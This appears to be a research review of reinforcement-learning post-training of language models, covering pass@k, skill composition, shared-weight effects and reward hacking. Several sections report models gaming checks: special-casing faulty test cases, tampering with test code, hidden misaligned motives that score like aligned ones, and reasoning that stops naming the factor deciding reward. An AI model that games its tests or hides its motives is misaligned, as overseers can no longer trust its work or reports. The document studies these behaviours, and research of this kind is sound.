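Yue and colleagues tested models at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p limit of 0.95, which excludes some responses the policy could give. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0 in their own training runs, so a response could be available in training and still be missing from the test.

Lucky guesses distort the results in the other direction. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked among them at random would find the right answer to 64 percent of the problems within 1,024 attempts and to nearly all of them within 8,192. A language model's wrong answers are not spread evenly, but if its answers vary widely, pass@k can rise without any correct reasoning.

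Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems with an average accuracy below 5 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, it had sound solutions to five of the six problems that the researchers could judge. Their programming results are less likely to be luck because a guess would rarely pass every test.

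Small tests can make a crossing look more certain than it is. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with a reward-trained version on 30 mathematics problems. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and pass@4 through pass@16 by about 4.8 points, but pass@64 fell by one problem, from 20 solved to 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the starting model had failed.

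Verma concluded that training had sharpened the model without expanding what it could do, and cancelled a planned longer run. Solving one fewer problem is no evidence of a loss, because a problem with a 1-in-64 chance of success goes unsolved in 64 attempts more than a third of the time. The model's failure to solve any of the other ten is more informative, but if those ten were a random sample of its unsolved problems, training could have made up to about a quarter of such problems solvable and still produced this result reasonably often. Verma describes the result as decisive only for that setup, and notes that the experiment did not test much longer training on more varied tasks.

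### Prolonged training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, tried longer training at NVIDIA. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 16,000 GPU-hours, in eight successive runs, on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and 96 kinds of logic puzzle. To prevent the model from settling too early, they sampled at a high temperature, loosened the upper clipping limit and added a small KL penalty. They also replaced the penalty's reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the model being trained. Average scores rose by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on the puzzles.

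Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the answer format. The starting model kept putting its answers in a box when the instructions specified tags, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. After training, it did well on these easy tasks, but it often made no meaningful progress on some harder types of puzzle, which Liu and colleagues attribute to missing skills or background knowledge.

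The report on this training doesn't compare the models at large k, but Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the training, did. They drew up to 8,192 samples for each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 for each puzzle. A later version of the model solved 48 questions that the starting model had not, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved 2,388.

Testing the same model twice would also produce some apparent gains and losses, because a rare solution can turn up in one set of samples and not the other. This noise should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 48 gains against 175 losses. It could explain the 16 gains and 23 losses that Wu and colleagues counted for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14B model from Microsoft.

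Results for particular puzzles varied much more than the totals suggest:

- On a difficult graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 percent. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved everything.
- On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4 to 28 percent. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model reached 40 percent and the trained one only 30.
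- On three other kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

The graph-colouring result shows that reward can make a minority response dominant, as it did in the hack. The third group is the best evidence here that longer training can reach solutions the starting model would hardly ever give. AIME 2024 is less useful because even guessing could do well with 8,192 attempts. The starting model solved 93.3 percent of the problems within that many attempts, compared with 83.3 percent for an earlier version of the trained model.

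Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8 to 36.0 percent), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9 to 55.2 percent). Yue and colleagues found a similar advantage at every number of attempts for a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning can contain steps the model would not have sampled.

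### Problems the starting model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a direct counterexample to the view that reward training can't take a model beyond its starting abilities. They built puzzles around Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design machines that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming notation for the puzzles, so a model could not have memorized solutions written in it.

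In one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures put its average chance of success below about 0.023 percent. Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress, as expected from the sampling limit. Rewarding programs for the share of test cases they passed led to improvement, but only for about 100 steps. At that point, fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's programs were complete solutions.

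The researchers then took a model that had trained on partial credit for a while and switched to rewarding only complete solutions. Its success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to almost 100 percent.

Sun and colleagues describe the jump as a moment of discovery and call it *grokking*, meaning sudden improvement after a long plateau. But any rare response grows slowly at first when it is rewarded, which could also explain the jump. They sampled 768 responses in each step, so a success rate of 0.01 percent would produce one success about every 13 steps. Starting from that rate, the success rate could stay near zero for most of the run and then rise quickly, without any change in how the model approached the puzzles. The training curve alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

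Either way, this is strong evidence that reward can do more than reinforce outputs that were already common. It is still consistent with the claim that reward needs varied outputs to select from. Partial credit worked because the model already produced programs that passed different numbers of tests, and rewarding the ones that passed more made complete solutions likely enough to sample.

Partial credit doesn't always work. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Methods that used more frequent rewards, encouraged varied responses or assigned credit more precisely all failed to get the model past zero. Adding easier examples to the training set succeeded, with no change to the algorithm. Some of the failures could be due to implementation, because several of the failed methods had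 no official code and the researchers wrote their own versions.

Rewarding a model on easier problems can make a rare response much more common by strengthening the steps that response requires. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes all ten in only about 0.1 percent of attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90 percent, the model completes all ten in about 35 percent of attempts, even if it never solved a ten-step problem during that training. The starting probability of a complete response can therefore be a poor guide to how hard the response is to teach.

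### New combinations of known skills

The same reasoning suggests that a model could learn to combine skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but not combinations such as f(g(x)). Reward training then helped the models learn the combinations and apply them in new settings.

*Select and Improve* reports a different result for chains of calculations in finite fields, which are number systems with a limited set of values. Models were rewarded for solving chains of three to five parts. They improved substantially if their earlier supervised examples included two-part chains. If the examples covered only the separate calculations, reward training brought no improvement, although the models could do every part. The paper notes the tension with Yuan's result and concludes that some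 examples of chaining are essential in this setting. One possible reason is that models without such examples almost never wrote a complete chain, but checking this would require measuring how often they did.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares pass@k before and after reward training. When supervised training had taught the separate skills well but not the combined task, the reward-trained model's lead over its starting model grew as k rose to 512. When supervised training had already covered the combined task, the two models' scores converged, much as Yue and colleagues had found. So the same reward method can look like sharpening or like a new ability, depending on what the model learned beforehand. Even where the trained model leads at 512 attempts, the starting model may have had up to about a half-percent chance of solving any one problem on each attempt.

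The choice of reward tasks also matters:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models rewarded on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 percent on each, but usually failed when a problem required both. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.
- According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills gave less help with combined tasks.
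- *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems into one and then tested models on chains of three. A 4B model scored 69.4 percent, compared with 40.3 percent after ordinary reward training. Since the second figure is already 40 percent, three-part solutions were not rare for this model.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied which kinds of solution a model learned as well as how many problems it solved. In the Countdown task, a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Park and colleagues represented each solution as a tree showing how the model broke the calculation into parts. After reward training, the model could solve problems with more numbers than it had trained on and use tree shapes it had not seen in training. It learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on those that branched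 mostly to the right. This is good evidence that the model reused parts of solutions in new arrangements, but it doesn't show that the starting model had no chance of producing those arrangements.

### Reward training on early checkpoints

Most models in the pass@k dispute had already finished pretraining, and some had also trained on example answers. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested whether those earlier stages affect the outcome. They pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO directly to checkpoints saved along the way. At the checkpoint after only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 percent and also raised pass@32.

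When Bansal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning first, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The reward training that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that sharpening appears because the model has already seen correct solutions to the same questions, which leaves little to find during reward training. This agrees with the result for combined skills, where the curves converged only if supervised training had covered the task.

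The rise in pass@32 that they call "expansion" can occur without any new solutions. If a model solves every problem with probability 2 percent, its pass@32 is about 48 percent. Raising that probability to 18 percent takes pass@32 to almost 100 percent, even if the starting model could have sampled every solution. Yue and colleagues often saw starting models catch up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so the starting model here might also catch up after more than 32. The result does show that direct reward training helped with problems the model seldom solved, not only those it already solved reliably.

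The early results also varied by random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some training runs failed to improve the model, and the reported scores exclude them. In the OLMo 2 experiments with random and correct rewards, a checkpoint at 34 billion tokens gained almost nothing even from correct rewards. Bansal and colleagues used pretraining text that was about a fifth high-quality mathematics, which may explain part of the difference.

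Their experiments with harder competition problems support this explanation. Direct reward training was less effective on these problems, and a model four times as large started with higher scores but did not improve by more. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the 1B model's pretraining made the gains from reward training much larger.

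## What else changes when one response is rewarded

In the small policy with one logit per response, rewarding a response affects the others only because all the probabilities must sum to one. A language model uses the same weights for every response to every prompt, so an update that makes one correct program more likely can also change how the model answers a history question. The side effect of a single update is usually tiny, but a training run makes many updates, and side effects in the same direction add up.

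### How a reward on one prompt affects another

Suppose the algorithm updates on a sampled response y′. For a small step, the log-probability of some other response y, to the same prompt or a different one, changes by about

step size × advantage of y′ × K(y, y′),

where K(y, y′) is the inner product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. K is positive when the weight changes that favour y′ also favour y, negative when they work against y, and zero when they don't affect it.

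Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, average these effects over everything the model samples, following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland and by Tomihari. The result is a sum over the N training prompts:

rate of change of log p(y) = (1/N) × Σ Cov(r(y′), K(y, y′)).

Each covariance is taken over the model's possible responses y′ to one prompt. Training on a prompt raises y's probability if the rewarded responses have gradients more similar to y's than the unrewarded responses do. In the small policy, the term in the sum for y's own prompt is y's probability times its advantage, minus an amount that is the same for every response. The terms for other prompts exist only because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

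Frequency matters here too, because each covariance depends on how often the model gives each response. Suppose a faulty checker accepts a wrong answer h on some prompts and rejects it on others, and an update on h at one prompt affects h equally at all of them. Each prompt then contributes K × p(h) × (r(h) − V), where V is the model's pass rate, the share of its responses that the checker accepts. If K is 1, V is 0.6 and the model gives h 5 percent of the time on every prompt, each prompt where the checker accepts h contributes +0.02 and each prompt where it rejects h contributes −0.03.

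If h is rewarded on half the prompts, the total is negative, and h can become less likely even on those prompts. The total is positive only if h is rewarded on more than 60 percent of prompts. That threshold rises as the model's pass rate improves, so the same error can spread early in training and become less common later. Prompts where the model gives h more often count for more in the total.

### An experiment with multiplication

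Li and colleagues tested this on a transformer with about 100,000 weights, using 64 multiplication problems with both numbers between 2 and 9. The model answers with one of 100 two-digit strings, so they could calculate every probability exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

For each problem, the checker accepts the correct product and one wrong string, which keeps the rate of wrongly accepted answers constant. The researchers varied how many problems share the same wrong string, from one to all 64. Supervised training beforehand gave the model an accuracy of 44.1 percent and a slight tendency to produce the accepted wrong strings.

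The share of rewarded responses that were wrong, averaged over problems, started at 0.128. After 400 training steps, it was 0.025 ± 0.005 when only one problem accepted each wrong string, and 0.160 ± 0.050 when all 64 accepted the same one (means and standard errors over ten runs). True accuracy reached 97.4 percent in the first setting and 84.0 percent in the second.

The fall to 0.025 is clear, but the rise to 0.160 is smaller than its standard error. One of the ten runs ended at 0.56, while the median was 0.11, slightly below the starting value. These runs used Adam, a common optimizer, at the smallest learning rate that came within 0.001 of the best final reward. Larger steps or GRPO gave a much clearer rise from the starting share.

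| Training method | One problem accepts each wrong string | All problems accept the same wrong string |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −0.104 ± 0.004 | +0.028 ± 0.050 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 ± 0.084 |
| GRPO, eight samples per problem | −0.103 ± 0.004 | +0.663 ± 0.079 |

At every setting where training converged, wrong answers made up more of the rewarded responses when more problems accepted the same string. Whether that share ended above or below its starting value depended on the learning rate. At the two largest learning rates, accuracy collapsed, and even strings that only one problem accepted became a larger share of the rewarded responses in every run.

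To check whether shared weights were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the same transformer and trained it on that problem alone. Doubling the number of problems that shared a wrong string then raised the string's final share by only 0.002, compared with 0.021 for the shared model, and the interval for the separate copies included zero. When all 64 problems accepted the same string, the copies reduced its share by 0.090 and ended with 95.9 percent accuracy. Because the architecture, starting weights and rewards were all the same, this is strong evidence that shared weights were responsible.

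The starting model also mattered. In the main experiment, supervised training had taught each wrong string mainly on the problems where it would be rewarded. In another version, the researchers taught the model one wrong string on every problem and varied only which problems rewarded it. When half of them did, the wrong share ended 0.069 lower than in a control without shared weights. The model now also produced the string on problems where it wasn't rewarded, and training on those problems made the string less likely. Frequent errors are therefore not always reinforced, because frequency strengthens a problem's effect on an error whether the reward makes that error more or less likely.

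This matters when repairing a checker. The researchers compared two repairs that removed equally many wrongly accepted answers. One removed a single string that every problem accepted, and the other removed 64 different strings. At the smaller learning rate, the first repair gave a true accuracy 8 points higher, but a control without shared weights showed a gap of 6 points, so weight sharing explains little of the difference. At the larger learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

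The analysis of a repeated wrong string covers only one way problems affect each other, and Li and colleagues found that others have effects about as large. In a larger model, problems might also share a faulty procedure, such as skipping a check, that produces different text each time.

### Whether reward training inherits or amplifies hacks

Li and colleagues propose that this mechanism explains conflicting results about reward hacking. Some researchers find that a model's hacks originate before reward training, which merely preserves them. Others find that training turns a small tendency to hack into a dominant one.

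The optimum under a KL penalty supports the first view, because a wrong program that passes the tests stays as likely relative to a correct one as it was before training. Studies of random checking errors also point this way. Li and colleagues report that Rad and colleagues found that these errors change how long training takes but not where it ends, as long as the checker is better than chance.

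Real test suites make a different kind of error, because they accept the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 Python problems. The training runs used either the original tests, about three per problem, or a separate set of about 105 per problem. Before training, about 15.3 percent of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set. During training on the original tests, this share was 14.5 percent in the first quarter of the run and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference well within the noise.

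The errors also occurred on largely the same problems as before training. The more often the untrained model passed a problem with a faulty program, the more reward such programs tended to receive on that problem during training (rank correlation 0.80). For 11 recurring errors, Zhang sampled programs from three untrained models and kept only those that the original tests accepted. For nine of the 11, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the accepted programs from the trained models.

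Some accepted programs failed the larger set only because the extra tests have faults. Zhang checked all 2,821 accepted programs that failed it and confirmed that 47.6 percent were wrong. The reward could favour bad code, because in about 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger set, and those programs received all the positive advantage in their groups.

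The models trained with the two sets of tests nevertheless performed almost equally well on new problems. The one trained with the larger set was ahead by 0.2 points, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. Results were similar for two other small models, with the share of suspect programs flat in one and falling in the other. But 400 training steps improved performance on new problems by only 2 to 3 points in either condition, so any amplification would have been hard to detect. There was also no growth in a preregistered continuation to 800 steps.

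*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Its task is to combine numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and a model can earn the reward either by solving the problem or by tampering with the test code. When about 1 percent of the supervised fine-tuning examples showed cheating, larger models cheated almost every time within a few hundred steps of reward training, while base models without those examples did not. The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

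Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors to the checker for arithmetic tasks. Training plateaued or collapsed depending on the error pattern, and the checker's overall error rate did not predict which would happen.

The word "inherited" covers two different claims. Countdown-Code's models inherited cheating in the sense that they needed examples of it before the reward made it far more common. The Qwen3-4B hack that rose from 0.09 percent followed the same course. Zhang's result concerns the proportion of wrong programs among those that passed, which would stay the same if the reward made correct and incorrect programs more common by the same factor.

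Li and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how widely each hack works. An error that passes one problem's tests is usually useless on the next problem, while editing the test code works on all of them. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the relevant quantity in either study. Zhang's flat share also doesn't quite match the multiplication experiment, where errors specific to one problem became rarer. A hack that always works also has an ordinary reward advantage on hard problems, even without any effect between prompts, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the contrast.

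### Features that the reward ignores

The reward for a program may depend only on whether it passes the tests, but GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the response, including the comments, the variable names and the wording that sets the explanation's tone. Incidental features of a successful response don't necessarily become more common, because subtracting a baseline gives failed responses a negative advantage, which makes any features they share with the successful ones less likely.

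Suppose two of eight responses are correct, with advantages of +0.75 each, and six are wrong, with advantages of −0.25 each. If a phrase appears in 30 percent of both kinds, the expected upward push from the correct responses is 2 × 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.45, and the wrong responses cancel it with a downward push of 6 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.45. If the phrase appears in 40 percent of correct responses and 30 percent of wrong ones, the upward push is 0.60 and the downward push is still 0.45, so the phrase becomes more common even though it had no effect on correctness.

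An incidental feature can also spread even if it doesn't generally correlate with reward. It may happen to appear more often in the successful responses of an early batch. Or it may belong to the more frequent of two equally rewarded responses, which an ordinary policy gradient tends to make more likely relative to the other.

### Motives that earn the same reward

The same drift could affect why a model behaves as it does. A model might complete a coding task because it is disposed to help the user or to score well, and testing the finished program can't show which. Geodesic represents this with three internal patterns. One usually fails at the task. The other two, one aligned and one misaligned, usually succeed during training, but outside training the misaligned one behaves differently and usually fails.

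The policy samples a pattern, which then produces the action. The algebra is the same as for three ordinary responses, so whichever of the two equally rewarded patterns starts out more common becomes even more common relative to the other.

In the earlier example with three responses, A went from 30 to about 95 percent and B from 10 to about 4 percent by the time failures were down to 1 percent. If A is the aligned pattern and B is a misaligned one that always fails outside training, the model succeeds outside training about 95 percent of the time. If the two starting probabilities are swapped, it succeeds about 4 percent of the time, even though the reward curve during training is identical.

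This result holds only if the two rewards are exactly equal, because even a small difference eventually outweighs a head start. Geodesic mentions that a difference could arise if a model with a hidden motive occasionally acts on it during training. The honest motive would then account better for the behaviour that earns reward, and could gain weight despite starting with less. The result also depends on the assumption that a language model's motives behave like separate options with adjustable probabilities.

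Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues as a demonstration with real language models. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, the researchers put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each of a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on example answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, and the fine-tuned model chose each name about half the time.

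They then trained it with a reward for correct answers on label A alone. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent under label A and fell from 40 percent to zero under label B, although the questions were the same and training had never used that label. Training on label B had the opposite effect. (One might expect the accuracy under label A to double along with the use of Alice. It did approximately double, from 30 to 60 percent, in preliminary tests that sampled the answers instead of using greedy decoding.)

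Reward on some prompts changed behaviour on others, and this result held for three other models, including one with 27 billion weights. But the motives weren't equally rewarded. Bob refused every question under label A and earned nothing, so the reward favoured Alice.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to Geodesic's model. Questions were labelled with years, and each of three characters answered questions up to its own cutoff year and refused later ones. Examples of the characters with 2024, 2025 and 2026 cutoffs made up 80, 15 and 5 percent of the fine-tuning data, respectively. The researchers first rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025, which both the 2025 and 2026 characters answer.

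After that stage, the model used the 2025 cutoff 81 percent of the time, leaving at most 19 percent for the 2026 cutoff. The odds of 2025 over 2026 had been about 3 to 1 in the examples and were now more than 4 to 1. The frequency effect predicts such an increase when rewards are equal, though a change of that size could have other causes. A further stage rewarded answers to questions labelled 2026. Only one character was rewarded on these questions, and that character's share rose to 96 percent. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero because none of the characters answered them.

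Barzdukas and colleagues built the link between character and behaviour into the model, and they acknowledge that natural failures may look quite different. When they distinguished the characters by reasoning language instead of by name, the link was weaker. A model trained to reason in Chinese under label B sometimes went back to English under label A and, rarely, answered correctly.

### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

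A 2025 experiment shows that training can spread a behaviour even when none of the training examples contain it. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the listed test cases was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially, which they counted as a hack. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, it hacked 28 percent of the time.

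The researchers then sampled ten responses to each problem, kept honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks using a language model and a manual check. This left 146 examples. They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before. The rate was nearly as high as after ordinary training only on hacks, although that comparison run kept the system prompt in its training data.

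The most useful control used the same examples but kept the original system prompt. Hacking fell, as expected when a model is trained on its own honest answers, so the change of prompt was essential. By the q − p rule, hacks should become rarer because the data contained none. But the data contained much more discussion of the tests than the model would write without the encouraging prompt. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent pointed out that one was wrong.

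Training can increase hacking overall even when the examples contain no hacks, if it makes the model write more about passing tests and such reasoning often leads to a hack. Results for other models are consistent with this. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, so there was more hacking for honest examples to reduce. In every model, training without the encouraging prompt still led to more hacking than training with it.

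This transfer between models is also evidence that the effect does not come only from a hidden signal in the data. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data generated by a closely related model, even when the text has no visible connection to the trait. This might have contributed to the increase in GPT-4o-mini, which was the largest, but it should not carry over so consistently to different base models.

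A commenter proposed that the filter itself created the pressure to hack. On problems that are hard to hack, writing about the tests and then answering honestly is about as close to a hack as a response can get. If the filter mostly removes problems that are easier to hack, the remaining examples could be closer to hacking than is usual for their type of problem. The researchers replied that with ten samples per problem, they could often find an honest response even where hacking was common. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. Several commenters suggested training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, to test whether the reasoning causes the effect.

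The experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than a policy gradient, and its researchers think the mechanism is almost certainly not why current leading models hack. The experiment is relevant to reward training because a reward that checks only the answer treats the preceding reasoning the same way their filter did.

### Reasoning that no longer serves the answer

Reward training can also preserve reasoning that has little effect on the result. In one experiment, a model approved or rejected loan applications and earned reward according to a rule it was never told, such as approving applicants of a certain nationality. It wrote out its reasoning before each decision. When researchers made the trained model answer without reasoning first, it still made mostly the same decisions, with a small loss of accuracy.

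One explanation is that the text was once associated with reward and later became superfluous. Early in training, reasoning that mentioned the right nationality often came before the right decision, so both became more likely. The model also learned to make the decision directly from the application. From then on, responses scored the same with or without the reasoning. How often the model kept writing it would then depend on how common it had already become. Researchers call such leftovers *vestigial reasoning*, after organs that have lost their function.

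The same explanation accounts for why the model sometimes stopped mentioning the factor that decided the reward. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve applicants with a negative net income. A model that discusses income will usually argue for approving people who earn more, which is the wrong decision. Responses that reason about income therefore usually go unrewarded, so training makes that reasoning rarer, even though income determines every reward.

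The test without reasoning shows that the trained model didn't need the text, but the text may have been useful earlier in training. A length penalty would probably remove much of it. Some researchers advise against such a penalty because it might teach a model to compress its reasoning into a form that people can't follow.

### The goblins in OpenAI's models

Most of these experiments used small models or artificial tasks. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in widely used products, whose answers began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

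With GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. On average, responses with this setting mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The setting's instructions called for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

Training helps explain the use of creature words such as "goblin". OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without these words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score responses with these words higher. Nobody had intended this, but a feature with even a slight advantage will spread if training repeats the comparison often enough.

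The reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy instructions, but during training the words also became more common in responses without those instructions, by nearly the same relative amount. The decomposition by prompt predicts this if the two kinds of response depend on the same weights. An equal change in log-probability multiplies both rates by the same factor, however different they were at the start.

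OpenAI attributes another part of the spread to reused samples. Developers often include a model's own outputs in later supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Training on these examples can make a model mention creatures more often without rewarding it for doing so.

Training a model on its own unselected samples would leave its habits unchanged on average. But training on samples can spread a habit when they come from a different setting, such as the Nerdy personality, or from an earlier model that already had the habit.

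OpenAI did not report how much each cause contributed. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. The reused samples could explain this, but so could the faulty reward, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI then removed that reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. Making both changes was sensible, but a later drop in goblin mentions could not show which one caused it.

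## How experiments can separate reward from frequency

A capable model's most common answers are usually also the ones that are rewarded. If the model solves a problem in four samples out of five, both explanations predict that training will make the correct answer even more common.

Higher accuracy, lower entropy and more frequent use of a familiar style are therefore weak evidence for either explanation. Changes in how often the model produces its common failures and rare successes are more informative.

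### A crossed design

A crossed design includes common and rare responses, both rewarded and unrewarded. Suppose a policy chooses among four responses, two with probability 0.4 and two with probability 0.1, and one response in each pair earns a reward of 1 while the other earns 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantage is +0.5 for the rewarded responses and −0.5 for the others. The table compares one exact policy-gradient step of size 1 with a pure frequency effect, which here raises every probability to the power 1.1 and rescales the results.

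| Response | Probability before | Reward | Policy-gradient logit change | Probability after the policy gradient | Probability after pure sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | +0.20 | 0.481 | 0.411 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | +0.05 | 0.103 | 0.089 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.322 | 0.411 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.094 | 0.089 |

In both columns, the common success (A) gains and the rare failure (D) loses, so a researcher needs B and C to tell the policy gradient from sharpening. The policy gradient raises the rare success (B) and lowers the common failure (C), while sharpening does the reverse. Frequency affects only the size of the policy gradient's logit changes.

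Clay and colleagues ran a partly crossed experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a single problem from the 2025 AIME competition. They raised the prior probability of a correct answer by fine-tuning one copy on the solution, and lowered it by training another copy to make the solution less likely. They then trained each version with a reward for the correct answer alone, or with partial credit for five intermediate steps. The table gives the share of correct answers in 128 samples.

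| Starting model | Before reward training | Reward for the answer alone | Partial credit for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle row holds the starting model fixed, and the final accuracy was 10 or 92 percent depending on the reward. That is strong evidence of a reward effect on a response that was rare at the start. The answer-only column holds the reward fixed, and there the prior probability made the difference. (The unmodified model's rise to 10.2 percent is 13 correct answers instead of 5, so it may be partly luck.)

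Models sometimes learned from an all-or-nothing reward even when the rewarded response was unlikely at first. With this reward, Qwen2-7B went from 3.5 to 99.9 percent in the same researchers' film-quotation task, but Qwen2-1.5B went only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

The experiment has no random-reward condition, which would have shown how training affects each version when the reward carries no information. Its method of changing the prior probability is also imprecise. Fine-tuning on a solution teaches the model the steps as well as making the answer more frequent, and training against the solution may damage related skills. With partial credit, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6 while its share of correct answers stayed at zero, so it relearned some steps but never completed the solution.

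### Estimating the two effects from measured changes

A researcher can compute the log-probability of an exact response directly from the model before and after training. In the small policy, each change in log-probability equals the logit change minus a constant shared by all four responses, so the constant cancels in any comparison between them. The average change for A and B minus the average for C and D estimates the reward effect. The average for A and C minus the average for B and D estimates the frequency effect. The policy gradient gives a reward effect of 0.25 and a frequency effect of 0, while pure sharpening gives a reward effect of 0 and a frequency effect of 0.14.

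This estimate works because the average reward is 0.5. Suppose instead that the four responses account for only half of the policy's probability, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.05, and everything else the model produces is wrong. The average reward is then 0.25, and the logit changes are +0.15, +0.0375, −0.05 and −0.0125. The common responses now gain about 0.04 more than the rare ones on average, although the update rule is the same. If everything else were correct, the common responses would gain about 0.04 less than the rare ones. A researcher who studied only hard problems could therefore mistake ordinary policy-gradient training for a preference for common responses.

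With many responses, researchers can regress the measured changes on probability times advantage and on log-probability, with a separate constant for each prompt. The coefficient on log-probability then estimates any sharpening that doesn't depend on reward.

A cleaner method is to run the update twice from the same weights and on the same samples, swapping the 0 and 1 rewards the second time. The swap reverses the sign of each advantage, so for a small step the two policy-gradient updates are exact opposites, whatever the pass rate. Half the difference between the two results is the effect of the reward, and their average is the effect that doesn't depend on which responses were rewarded, such as a bias from clipping. The method works only briefly, because the two models soon start to generate different samples.

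Shared weights distort the simpler estimates. Suppose the rare success B resembles the common failure C, so that half of each one's update carries over to the other. B's logit then changes by 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, and C's by about −0.175. B has become less likely despite being rewarded, and the estimated frequency effect is 0.06 even though the algorithm does not favor frequent responses. The control used by Li and colleagues, with separate weights for each problem, removes effects between prompts but not between similar responses to the same prompt. Exchanging the rewards removes both, because the carried-over changes also reverse.

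Small samples cause a different problem, because a researcher who measured only the responses that appeared in a batch would conclude that training favours rare successes, while the expected update favours common ones. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives how much a single update changes the probability of the sampled token. Applied to the four responses, the formula gives a rise in log-probability of 0.27 when A is sampled and 0.57 when B is. B gains more per sample because it had more room to rise, but A is sampled four times as often. With eight samples, B would be missing from the batch 43 percent of the time.

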